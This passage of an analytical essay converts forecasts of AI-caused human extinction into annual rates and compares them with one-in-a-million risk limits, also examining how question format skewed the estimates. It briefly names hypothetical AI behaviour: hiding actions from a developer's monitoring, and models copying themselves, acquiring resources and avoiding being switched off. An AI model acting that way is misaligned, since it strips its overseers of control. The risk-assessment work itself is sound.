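The scale works well for the questions analysts usually get, such as whether a government will fall this year, because a minister rarely needs to distinguish a 1% chance of that from a 3% chance. But nearly all the disagreement about extinction falls inside the bottom category. An analyst would have to use "remote chance" for the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100, the XPT experts' 3%, and one in a million. The top of the category, 5%, is 50,000 times one in a million. American intelligence analysts have a similar scale, but its lowest phrase, "almost no chance", covers 1% to 5%, so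 one in a million falls below that range. The UN's climate panel uses "exceptionally unlikely" for 0% to 1%, which is narrower, but the top of that range is still 10,000 times one in a million.

Anthropic doesn't say that it uses any of these scales, and it may mean something much smaller than 5% by "very low", but readers can't know that. The phrase would be equally correct at 2%, so it can't be used to show that a model meets a one-in-a-million limit.

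Words can express a strict limit if someone attaches a number to them, as aviation regulators did with "extremely improbable". An AI company could likewise publish the probability range it means by "very low", along with the event and period the rating covers. Until it does, the arguments for its rating are more useful than the rating itself. For example, a reader can examine a claim that a model lacks the ability to hide its actions from the company's monitoring, and ask what would happen if its successor had that ability.

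## Putting estimates and targets in the same units

A limit of one in a million per year applies to each year separately, while most forecasters give a single probability of extinction before a date such as 2100. To compare the two, we convert the forecast to an annual rate, the constant yearly probability that would give the same probability of extinction over the whole period.

### The conversion

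Suppose extinction has the same small chance r of happening each year. The chance of getting through T years without it is e^(−rT), so the probability P that it happens at some point is 1 − e^(−rT). Rearranging gives

r = −ln(1 − P) / T

where ln is the natural logarithm. The XPT's forecasts for 2100 cover about 78 years, so the superforecasters' median of 0.38% gives

r = −ln(0.9962) / 78 = 0.003807 / 78 ≈ 0.000049

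or 4.9 in 100,000 per year. The AI experts' 3% gives 0.03046 / 78, or about 3.9 in 10,000 per year. The superforecasters' rate is about 49 times a limit of one in a million per year and 4,900 times a limit of one in 100 million. The experts' rate is about 390 times the looser limit and 39,000 times the stricter one.

For probabilities this low, dividing by the number of years gives almost the same answer as using the logarithm, but the difference matters for high ones. The median estimate among the AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 was 25% for the 74 years before 2100. Simple division gives 0.34% per year, but the correct rate is 0.39%, because humanity can only die out in a late year if it has survived all the earlier ones.

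Getting an estimate's deadline wrong also changes its annual rate. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly gives the estimate by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger as more than 10% within the next decade, but its opening summary has "this decade". Ten per cent over ten years is about 1% per year. If "this decade" runs to the end of 2030, the same 10% is nearly 2.5% per year. Growiec and Prettner treat Toby Ord's estimates of existential catastrophe as probabilities of extinction by 2100, although Hadshar notes that the estimates run to 2120. Shortening the period by twenty years raises the annual rate for Ord's 10% from AI by about a quarter.

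### The main estimates side by side

As of March 2026, users of the prediction platform Metaculus gave a mean probability of 5% to human extinction or near-extinction by 2100. Growiec and Prettner attribute about three percentage points of that to AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project with worried and sceptical forecasters. The worried group, all domain experts, put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

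In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff works from past events instead of asking a panel. He looks for groups of events that superhuman AI might belong to, such as the arrival of a much more intelligent species or the invention of a threatening technology, and estimates how often they led to extinction. The resulting probability that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines the groups. He calls the exercise rough, and it relies on many judgement calls, but it is at least a partly independent source of estimates.

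In the table, each period runs from roughly when people answered, and the figures for groups are medians unless marked otherwise.

| Who answered | Outcome | Probability | Years | Annual rate | Multiple of 1 in a million | Multiple of 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 8.2 | 1.2 in 10 million | 0.12 | 12 |
| XPT superforecasters | Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 28 | 1.1 in 100,000 | 11 | 1,100 |
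| XPT superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 78 | 4.9 in 100,000 | 49 | 4,900 |
| XPT AI experts | Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 8.2 | 2.4 in 100,000 | 24 | 2,400 |
| XPT AI experts | Extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 28 | 4 in 10,000 | 400 | 40,000 |
| XPT AI experts | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 78 | 3.9 in 10,000 | 390 | 39,000 |
| Metaculus users (mean) | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | About 3% | 75 | 4.1 in 10,000 | 410 | 41,000 |
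| Evan Hubinger | Extinction within ten years | Above 10% | 10 | Above 1 in 100 | Above 10,000 | Above 1 million |
| Freitas-Groff (range) | Extinction by 2070 | 0.01% to 17% | 50 | 2 in a million to 3.6 in 1,000 | 2 to 3,600 | 200 to 360,000 |
| Sceptics in the adversarial project | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 77 | 1.6 in 100,000 | 16 | 1,600 |
| Worried experts in the same project | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 77 | 2.9 in 1,000 | 2,900 | 290,000 |
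| Authors at AI venues, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 100 | 5.1 in 10,000 | 510 | 51,000 |
| The same authors (mean) | Extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 14.4% | 100 | 1.6 in 1,000 | 1,600 | 160,000 |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 74 | 3.9 in 1,000 | 3,900 | 390,000 |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | Catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 75 | 2.7 in 10,000 | 270 | 27,000 |
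| LEAP experts, rapid progress | Catastrophe by 2100 | 10% | 75 | 1.4 in 1,000 | 1,400 | 140,000 |
| Authors at AI venues, 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | 10% | None | Not convertible | – | – |
| Dario Amodei | Things go "really, really badly", no deadline | 25% | None | Not convertible | – | – |

Where the outcome is broader than extinction, the multiples overstate how far the probability that group assigns to extinction exceeds the limit, and the table can't show by how much.

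Converting the undated answers to annual risks requires assuming a period. The 10% from AI Impacts' 2024 survey comes to about 1 in 1,000 per year over a century, 1 in 10,000 over a thousand years, and one in a million over about 105,000 years. A century is a sensible guess, because a 100-year deadline made no difference to the median in the 2023 round. Grace and colleagues report a mean of 14.4% with the deadline, close to the 16.2% without it. AI Impacts uses such variations in wording to check that researchers' views are robust. But respondents may have paid little attention to the deadline, in which case we can't learn much about timing even from the answers that included one.

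Only the superforecasters' estimate for 2030 is below the one-in-a-million limit, and it is still twelve times the limit of one in 100 million.

### A rate that changes over time

A constant rate suits AI much less well than it suits asteroids, which are about as likely to hit the Earth in 2030 as in 2090. Freitas-Groff separates risks that recur every year from those that come with a one-time event, such as the creation of a new technology. If most of the danger comes in the few years after someone builds superhuman AI, an average over 78 years will be far too high for most years and far too low for those few.

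The forecasts for several dates let us check how the rate changes. Superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe a probability of 0.01% by 2030 and 0.73% by 2050. The rate for the years in between is

[ln(1 − 0.0001) − ln(1 − 0.0073)] / 20 ≈ 0.00036

or 3.6 in 10,000 per year. Up to 2030 the rate is only 0.12 in 10,000, so it rises about thirtyfold. The same calculation for the other catastrophe forecasts gives:

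| Catastrophes per 10,000 years | Until 2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 0.12 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| XPT AI experts | 4.3 | 24 | 15 |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 1.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 22 | 21 | 11 |

In 2022 both groups expected most of the risk to come later. When told in 2026 to assume rapid progress, LEAP's experts gave answers that imply about the same yearly risk before 2030 as in the following twenty years. Someone who expects rapid progress would therefore conclude that the dangerous period has begun or is about to begin.

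The superforecasters' extinction forecasts rise even more steeply. Their implied rate is about 0.12 in a million per year until 2030, 15 in a million from 2030 to 2050, and 70 in a million after that. Their average of 49 in a million per year is about 400 times the rate until 2030 and well below the rate after 2050. A yearly limit applies to each year, so the average isn't enough to tell whether the risk this year, or in any particular decade, is above the limit.

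These calculations subtract one median from another, which is only approximately right. Suppose three forecasters give these probabilities:

| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | Added after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.09 points |
| Ben | 0.02% | 3% | 2.98 points |
| Cara | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.2 points |

The median increase in individual forecasts was only 0.2 percentage points, although the median forecast rose by 0.68 points, from 0.02% to 0.7%. The two figures differ because different people hold the middle position at each date. The superforecasters' thirtyfold rise could easily be twentyfold or fiftyfold if calculated from each person's answers, but it is unlikely to disappear.

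Even careful respondents may disagree about when the risk starts. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts' 2024 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every *occupation*, the date was 2098. A respondent who expects extinction to become possible only with such machines could place the start of the risk in either half of the century, depending on which description they had in mind.

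### Extinction against core damage

The superforecasters' rate of 4.9 in 100,000 per year is about half the American benchmark for core damage, which is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. A developer could truthfully say that superforecasters put the yearly chance of AI wiping out humanity below the chance of a core melt that regulators allow for a single reactor. The AI experts' rate is about four times the benchmark, which still sounds fairly modest.

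But extinction kills everyone, while core damage may kill nobody if the containment holds. With eight billion people alive, the superforecasters' rate implies an average of about 390,000 deaths per year. A reactor that just meets the benchmark would be as dangerous only if each core damage accident killed nearly four billion people.

It is fairer to compare the risk of death for one person. At the superforecasters' rate, each person has about a 49-in-a-million chance per year of dying in an extinction caused by AI. The American objective limits the risk of prompt death for a nuclear plant's closest neighbours to about one in two million per year. The superforecasters' rate is about a hundred times higher and applies to everyone, wherever they live.

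### One reactor against all the world's AI

Nuclear limits apply to each reactor or plant. The XPT's forecasts and the two reference limits cover everyone's AI systems together, so we can compare them directly.

The comparison goes wrong if it divides the forecast but not the limit among developers. Suppose fifty developers contribute equally to the superforecasters' estimate of 49 in a million per year. Each contributes slightly less than one in a million and could claim to meet the limit, even though the worldwide risk is 49 times the limit. Counting models instead of developers makes the limit even easier to meet. A regulator that wants a limit for each developer has to divide the worldwide limit among them and decide what happens when a new developer arrives.

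Some of the risk may not be attributable to any one developer. In one scenario that Hadshar collected from the tournament's teams, AI systems fight each other for resources and humans are collateral damage. A combination of models could be deadly even if each model passed a test on its own.

To convert an estimate per invention into a yearly rate, we need to know how often such inventions appear. Freitas-Groff calculates from the record of past threatening inventions that a new one has between a 0.6% and a 6% chance of causing extinction. If one appeared every twenty years, a 0.6% chance each would give about 3 in 10,000 per year. Because no invention has ever caused human extinction, the 0.6% depends heavily on his starting assumption, as he acknowledges. That assumption treats rates near 0% and near 100% as equally plausible, and with it, about 80 inventions in a row without an extinction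 lower the estimate to 0.6%. Lowering it to one in a million would take about 500,000 such inventions.

### Medians against mean frequencies

Nuclear limits require a mean. Hadshar gives only medians for the XPT, but we can use them to calculate a minimum for the mean. Half of the 88 superforecasters said 0.38% or more, so even if the other half all said zero, the mean would be at least 0.19%, 24 times the one-in-a-million limit. Using the mean instead of the median can therefore lower the estimate by at most half, but it can raise it much more. If just one of the 88 said 50%, the mean would be at least 0.75%.

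Portfolio reports that 26% of respondents to AI Impacts' 2024 survey gave a probability of at least 25%. Their answers would make the mean at least 6.5% even if everyone else had said zero.

It is safer to average the probabilities first and then convert the average to an annual rate. The formula turns an answer of 100% into an infinite rate, so one such answer would make the average of the rates infinite.

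The nuclear convention requires the ordinary mean, but some analysts prefer the geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude and gives much less weight to high answers. The choice of mean can determine whether an estimate meets a target. For example, one of Freitas-Groff's groups consists of known threats to human survival, including asteroids, supernovae and biological attacks. Over fifty years, its ordinary mean is 0.0054%, or 1.1 in a million per year, which is just above the looser limit. Its geometric mean is 0.00037%, or about 0.07 in a million per year, which is well below it.

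A panel's mean still differs from an engineer's mean. An engineer averages over the possible values of a frequency, given what is known about the pumps, valves and operators. A panel's mean is an average across people, who may disagree about what kind of AI they are describing. The panel's mean can substitute for the engineer's only if each member's view deserves about the same weight.

### Safeguards that don't exist yet

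An engineer who calculates how often an existing plant will suffer core damage counts the safety equipment it has, while a forecaster who estimates the risk of extinction by 2100 also counts protections that people will add over the next several decades. In the XPT, participants with lower estimates argued that AI safety is a growing field and that AI systems may help with the work. They also expected regulation to succeed, and thought people would keep AI away from critical systems because the danger would be obvious. Others expected the opposite on every point, so we can't say how much of the 0.38% depends on future precautions.

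A low estimate of extinction risk could depend mostly on the forecaster's expectation that good safety work will happen. Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure that it will. She puts the risk at 0.1% if the work happens and 6% if it doesn't, so her overall estimate is about 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' median. If a government concludes from that estimate that AI is fairly safe and cancels the safety work, her estimate rises to 6%, which is about 790 times the one-in-a-million limit instead of about 50 times.

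Anyone using a forecast to decide how much protection is needed should therefore ask the forecasters for two probabilities, one assuming the precautions they expect and one assuming only those already in place. The second would be closer to what an engineer calculates. If nobody has asked for it, the forecasters' reasons at least show which precautions to watch for. LEAP's experts, for example, saw an even chance that a major government would restrict an AI system's initial release by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after that survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this because Anthropic had already released the models. Some of the experts who expected restrictions to come late thought that companies' voluntary restraint would substitute for government action, so if a company abandons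 its restraint, those experts lose a reason for their forecasts.

### Which results depend on the limit

Every panel median for extinction by 2100 exceeds both reference limits. Even the best-scoring superforecasters' median is about 11 times the looser limit. Using means instead of medians could at most halve that ratio, and allowing the annual rate to vary only moves the excess into later decades. Individual estimates can be lower, but even the lowest outside estimate that Hadshar lists, 0.0005% by 2120, is about 5 in 100 million per year, which is five times the stricter limit.

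The choice between superforecasters and AI experts affects the result only if the limit lies between their median estimates, which are about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,600 per year. If someone argued for a limit in that range, perhaps because of AI's expected benefits, AI would meet it according to the superforecasters but not the experts. Both medians would meet a limit looser than 1 in 2,600, but they exceed 1 in 100,000, the loosest limit that Russell's reasoning supports.

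For the years up to 2030, the superforecasters' median estimate is within the limit of one in a million per year, but the AI experts' median exceeds it.

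## Checking whether the question could have produced a one-in-a-million answer

The superforecasters' and AI experts' medians for extinction by 2100 exceed both reference limits, but this is weak evidence of a missed target if people who thought the risk was one in a million would have written 1% anyway. The Forecasting Research Institute found some reason to worry about this when it asked the public the tournament's questions.

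### The same people, asked twice

Alongside the XPT, the Institute surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Most were from Britain or the United States, according to a post the Institute wrote with Bridget Williams, and they answered only some of the tournament's questions. Answering in percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between the superforecasters' and the experts'. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he first wondered whether the Institute had learned anything by asking specialists instead of random people on the internet.

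*Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, an unrelated survey of 395 Americans on MTurk (Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks), found much the same number. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. The public's answer of 5% over a century or so therefore seems fairly stable.

The Institute then asked its own respondents the question again in a different form. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including tossing tails with a fair coin (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in a "1 in X" risk of extinction.

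| Median answer for 2100 | In percentages | As "1 in X", after ten examples | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

The 2% is about 260 times what a limit of one in a million per year allows. The 1 in 30 million is equivalent to about 1 in 2.3 billion per year, which is about 23 times lower than even the limit of one in 100 million. The same sample can therefore support the claim that AI fails both targets or that it easily meets them.

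Respondents' view of AI relative to other dangers changed little. When they answered in percentages, the median estimate for AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes, and in the second version it was half. If the examples had taught people something about AI, that proportion would probably have changed more. Respondents seem to have kept roughly the same feeling about the risk and expressed it with very different numbers.

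### Two explanations

Answering in percentages may inflate estimates of small probabilities. In daily life people mostly use percentages for things that happen fairly often, such as rain or a candidate winning an election, and the smallest whole percentage above zero is already 1%. Someone who thinks an event is possible but very unlikely may write 1% or 2% without meaning a chance of one in 100 or one in 50. Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. He recalled that she told a New York Times podcast she was an optimist about AI causing extinction, and when the interviewer asked whether she put the chance at zero, she said it was more like 15%.

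The list of examples may also have lowered the answers through anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. A respondent who thinks extinction is very unlikely, and has just read that a newborn has a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming president, may look for something even rarer.

To investigate this, the Institute ran another version with the lowest probabilities removed from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest one that remained. Karger thought they might be very bad at judging small probabilities, or might be using the lowest number on offer to say that the risk is very low. In either case, such a respondent would choose 1 in 10,000 if the list ended there and 1 in a billion if it went that far, so nobody could use the answer to tell whether a one-in-a-million target is met. Karger didn't say how many people answered like this,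 so it is hard to know how far they moved the median.

The lower answers are not obviously better than the higher ones. The geological record suggests a roughly 1 in 300,000 chance by 2100 of an eruption like those that accompanied past mass extinctions. For the total risk of extinction to be 1 in 15 million, humanity would have to survive at least 49 in 50 such eruptions, even if nothing else could kill everyone. That is possible, but few respondents can have had it in mind. The superforecasters' median for natural events alone was more than 600 times the public's "1 in X" median for all causes.

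### Why the experiment can't separate them

The second version changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time. To tell which one mattered, the Institute would have needed to change them separately:

| AI extinction by 2100 | Answer in percentages | Answer as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 2% | No data |
| Ten examples, some very rare | No data | 1 in 30 million |

If people who saw no examples wrote "1 in 100", the examples would have caused most of the fall, and if they wrote "1 in 10 million", the format would have. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results suggested a similar experiment. One group would see the rare examples as percentages, such as 0.0003% for a death by lightning, and the other would see only fairly common events in the "1 in X" format, such as rolling a five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100).

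The respondents were also answering for the second time. When a researcher returns with the same question and a list of rare events, some people will infer that their first answer was too high. Asking new respondents would avoid this problem.

One result from the first survey suggests that the percentage format doesn't explain all the high estimates. The public's median probability of extinction by 2030 was 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, for AI and 1% for nuclear war. People could therefore give very small numbers in percentages, at least when they thought there was too little time for the event to happen. But their median for AI rose a thousandfold, to 1%, when the deadline moved to 2050. Some of that increase may reflect real expectations about AI, and some may come from people switching from "practically impossible" to "unlikely".

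### What research on small probabilities offers

Researchers disagree about which format is better, and most of their studies are about how people understand a probability rather than how they produce one. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that for probabilities below 1%, frequencies such as 3 in 100,000 may work better than percentages, which need decimals. However, it warns against comparing "1 in X" figures, because some readers see the bigger number and think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. Any of the Institute's respondents who made the same mistake would have written a large X for a risk they considered high.

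The review *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) cites a 2009 study by Joslyn and Nichols in which people understood a weather forecast better as a probability than as a frequency, contrary to earlier research. In experiments that Joslyn published with other colleagues in 2008, the format mattered much less than whether the forecast matched the decision people had to make. If format generally has a modest effect, the ten examples probably did more than the "1 in X" wording to lower the public's answers. But people see weather forecasts all the time, so format may affect them much less there than when they have to invent a number for extinction.

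Experts can also struggle to produce small probabilities in their own field. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a project on oesophageal cancer in which medical specialists marked their estimates on a line labelled 0, 0.5 and 1. The specialists were uncomfortable with the scale because it gave them so little guidance, and they tended to space their marks to look neat. Nobody could have marked one in a million on a ten-centimetre line, because the mark would be a ten-thousandth of a millimetre from zero.

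Asking for frequencies didn't solve the problem, because this cancer is uncommon in the Netherlands and the specialists found it very hard or impossible to picture a hundred patients with a particular set of characteristics. The researchers also tried lotteries, in which an expert compares betting on the event with betting on a draw with known odds. The experts often found the situations too rare or unethical to imagine, and the method took too long. It would be even harder for a forecaster to picture a million worlds like ours, in one of which AI drives humans extinct.

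Coarse answer scales lose information too. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum describes a study of geopolitical forecasts in which the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her co-authors put forecasters' estimates into broader bins. Accuracy fell for everyone, and most for the best forecasters, so small differences in the original estimates carried real information. This is a good reason to let superforecasters write 0.38% rather than make them choose "under 1%", although geopolitical forecasters rarely have to distinguish one in a million from one in a thousand.

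### Testing on events with known rates

Before the tournament, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) warned that forecasting tournaments were badly suited to existential risk, where feedback on accuracy comes slowly if at all. The Institute sensibly plans to find out which method works by asking about very unlikely events that happen often enough for statisticians to know their rates, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. Researchers can ask one group for percentages, ask another in a different format, and see which comes closer to the recorded rate.

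Karger demonstrated the idea on Rodriguez during their interview. He asked her for the chance that a person in the United States would die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed below one in a million. He then told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that sting allergies probably killed more people and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the correct figure is about 1 in 50,000. The reference value *raised* her estimate by at least a factor of 14 and made it much more accurate.

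This is only one person's guess, but it shows that examples don't have to lower every answer. Rodriguez had a reason to put stings above lightning, so she could use the example as information. Someone comparing AI extinction with a lightning strike has no death records to use and may be responding only to the size of the number. Karger agreed that this was an important difference and suggested approaching it gradually. Researchers could next ask about something like the chance of a random person being killed by lightning in 50 years' time, for which past records are useful but not decisive.

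In September 2024, Karger said that Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on how people forecast events with low and middling probabilities. Early results suggested that some methods gave more accurate forecasts than others, but the researchers had forecasts from only a few hundred people, and Karger did not know whether the finding would hold. Neither Atanasov nor the Institute appears to have published the results since, so there is still no tested method for asking people about risks this small.

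For now, a questionnaire could at least ask in steps. Forecasters would first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and then a number within that range. This would make them think about the number of zeros before choosing a digit, though the ranges offered could still influence their answers.

### Whether experts and superforecasters are affected

Karger also said in 2024 that the Institute had not tried the second version of the question on experts or superforecasters. The Institute does not appear to have published such a test since, so the evidence about these groups is indirect.

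Some evidence suggests that other people's estimates influenced the forecasters. The Institute gave participants background information on each risk, including any earlier expert estimates. Karger recalled an expert basing a forecast on the risk estimates in Toby Ord's book, and a superforecaster replying that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. The superforecaster had a point, but it is reasonable to consult earlier estimates when there are no data. If all thirty experts on a panel do so, however, the panel may contain far fewer than thirty independent judgements, and all of the experts can repeat the same error.

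A member of the Forecasting Research Institute's staff, commenting in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect on the public had surprised the team. They expected a smaller effect in the tournament, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. The Institute later checked 38 short-run questions and reported that experts and superforecasters both did substantially better than the educated public, which gives this expectation some support.

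The percentage format could have inflated even settled views. An AI researcher who has discussed "p(doom)" for years has probably always heard it in percentages, so any inflation from that format would have affected the researcher's opinion before the tournament began. Asking again as "1 in X" might only produce the same opinion in different notation. A small change between formats would show that the expert was consistent, but the original number could still be inflated.

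The answers themselves are better evidence. The superforecasters gave 0.0001%, or one in a million, for AI extinction by 2030, so the form accepted tiny percentages and they were willing to use them. Of the 163 answers for 2100, one was about 1 in 100 billion, and roughly a twentieth of the nonzero answers were about one in a million or lower. The stricter reference limit allows about 1 in 1.3 million over the same period. Participants could therefore report a risk low enough to meet either target, and a few did.

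Of the 29 AI experts, 27 put the chance of extinction by 2100 at roughly 0.1% or more. For the group's median to meet the one-in-a-million limit, at least 13 of those 27 would have to divide their answers by more than ten, and most of the 13 by much more.

The superforecasters' median would meet the limit if it were about fifty times lower. In orders of magnitude, that is less than a third of the public's shift. The AI experts' median would have to fall about 390-fold, a little under half of the public's shift. Even if the Institute's staff are right that the effect on specialists is smaller, it would have to be very much smaller for the comparison with the looser target to be reliable. The superforecasters' 0.38% is unlikely to be just a by-product of the percentage sign, since they chose far lower numbers elsewhere on the same form. But a fiftyfold error is plausible, given that a change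 to the question moved the public's answers by a factor of 600,000.

### A checklist for reading an estimate

Five details of an elicitation help to show whether it could have detected a risk as low as the target.

1. **Answer format.** Find out whether people wrote a percentage, filled in "1 in X", marked a line or chose a word. If researchers used two formats and got similar answers, the estimate deserves more trust. A single format leaves the question open.

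2. **Lowest permitted answer.** Check that people could give an answer as low as the target, which the Harvard audience's bands didn't allow. A form can also permit a tiny answer but discourage it. Someone dividing 100% among five outcomes, as AI Impacts asks, has to write 0.0001% for one of them and make the other four add up to 99.9999%.

3. **Examples shown.** Look for any numbers that respondents saw before answering, including earlier estimates in the background reading. A list that stops at 1 in 1,000 and a list that continues to 1 in 10 million may produce different medians from the same people.

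4. **Rounding.** If many answers are exactly 1%, 5% or 10%, small differences between groups mean little. Rounding can also make a median look more certain than it is. A commenter on the tournament's results noted that the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median on total extinction risk was narrow, with an upper end only about twice the lower end. Another replied that rounded answers bunch together and could make it so. The interval covers the luck of which superforecasters took part, and leaves out any error that the question caused in all of them.

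5. **Share of zero answers.** Seven of the tournament's 163 answers on AI extinction by 2100 were exactly zero, and six of those came from superforecasters. A zero can mean that the person thinks extinction is impossible or that they rounded down from one in a billion. A few zeros hardly affect a median, but a geometric mean can't include them without becoming zero, so analysts often leave them out and thereby raise the result. If a large share of a panel answers zero, the researchers should ask those people again with room for smaller numbers.

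## Finding out why the forecasters did not converge

A badly designed question can raise or lower everyone's answers, but it can't easily explain why two groups who answered it stayed far apart. In the XPT, superforecasters and AI experts exchanged arguments for months. The AI experts' median probability of AI extinction by 2100 fell from about 6% to 3% over the tournament, and the superforecasters' fell from about 0.5% to 0.38%.

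Whether the groups converged after exchanging arguments depends on how the gap between them is measured. In percentage points, it roughly halved, from 5.5 to 2.6. As a ratio, which is more useful for a very low limit, it stayed near ten, going from about twelve to about eight. Both medians fell, so the superforecasters moved away from the experts' initial median.

Karger doubted that the movement was statistically significant. With only about thirty AI experts, a few changed answers can shift the median a long way. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023), the tournament's full report, describes "minimal convergence of beliefs".

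### A second attempt with 22 people

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and much more support. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes this adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of AI extinction below 1% in the XPT. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended these participants.

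Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Losing control to AI didn't count on its own, so the answers are closer to extinction estimates than the answers to AI Impacts' surveys are.

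| Medians | More worried group | Less worried group | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, start | About 6% | About 0.5% | 5.5 | 12 |
| XPT, end | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 8 |
| 2023 project, start | 25% | 0.10% | 24.9 | 250 |
| 2023 project, end | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 170 |

Arguments made during the project explain little of this movement. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover, which the definition of catastrophe excluded. Only one cited a better understanding of the evidence about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

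Answers also varied widely within each group, which the medians don't show. The sceptics' final answers ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, with a mean of 0.46%, about 60 times what a limit of one in a million per year allows. The concerned participants' answers ranged from 2.4% to 55%, so the most worried sceptic nearly agreed with the least worried member of the other group.

The Institute picked people for their opposing views, so the 170-fold gap doesn't measure how divided AI researchers or forecasters are in general. The project is better evidence about why such people continue to disagree. Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations: that the two sides had not engaged properly, that they expected different things by 2030, that they expected different things in the longer run, and that they disagreed about how the world works.

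### Whether the two sides had engaged

Some XPT participants complained that the discussion was thin. Damien Laird wrote that his team seemed to comment and message less as the tournament went on. McCluskey, the superforecaster unusually worried about AI, admitted he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people could regard recent AI progress as hype, and was unprepared to argue with them. Other critics thought a few months, spread over many questions, was too little time to absorb an unfamiliar argument.

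The 2023 project did much to fix this. The median sceptic worked on it for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view. Sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and could question specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

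At the end, the Institute asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side. The two groups' lists were similar. Concerned participants knew that sceptics thought killing everyone would be hard and distrusted theories without real examples. Sceptics knew that the other side considered alignment, the task of making AI pursue what people want, a hard and unsolved technical problem.

The match wasn't perfect. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's arguments left out the first one on that group's own list, that *survival* requires many things to go right. Some participants also said that the other group had misunderstood them, and the Institute didn't ask everyone whether they felt understood.

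Rosenberg and colleagues regard the results as moderate evidence that poor engagement was not the main cause of the disagreement. Karger went further in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, saying he thought the hypothesis could be rejected and he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours of work would have produced agreement. Nobody has tested that, but after 80 hours the sceptics' median had risen by only 0.02 percentage points. Thin discussion may have widened the XPT's gap somewhat, but better discussion is unlikely to close it.

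### Events that could change their minds by 2030

If the two sides disagreed mainly about the next few years, some event before 2030 should bring their forecasts closer together. Participants and staff suggested about 250 such events. For the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely each event was and what they would think the risk of catastrophe was if it happened.

The event that promised to reduce disagreement most was a finding about dangerous abilities. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would have to conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the result with the pair of participants in the middle of their ranking, under invented names:

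| | Catastrophe by 2100 | If testers find these abilities | If they don't | Chance that they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake, sceptic | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% | 15% |
| Yael, concerned | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% | 31.5% |

The pair starts 22.7 percentage points apart. The gap grows to about 30 points if testers find the abilities and shrinks to about 19 if they don't. Both people think testers are more likely not to find them, so on average the gap narrows by about one percentage point, or 5%. Nearly all of the narrowing comes from Yael becoming less worried if testers don't find the abilities.

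Most sceptics would react more strongly than Blake. If testers found the abilities, the sceptics' median estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance.

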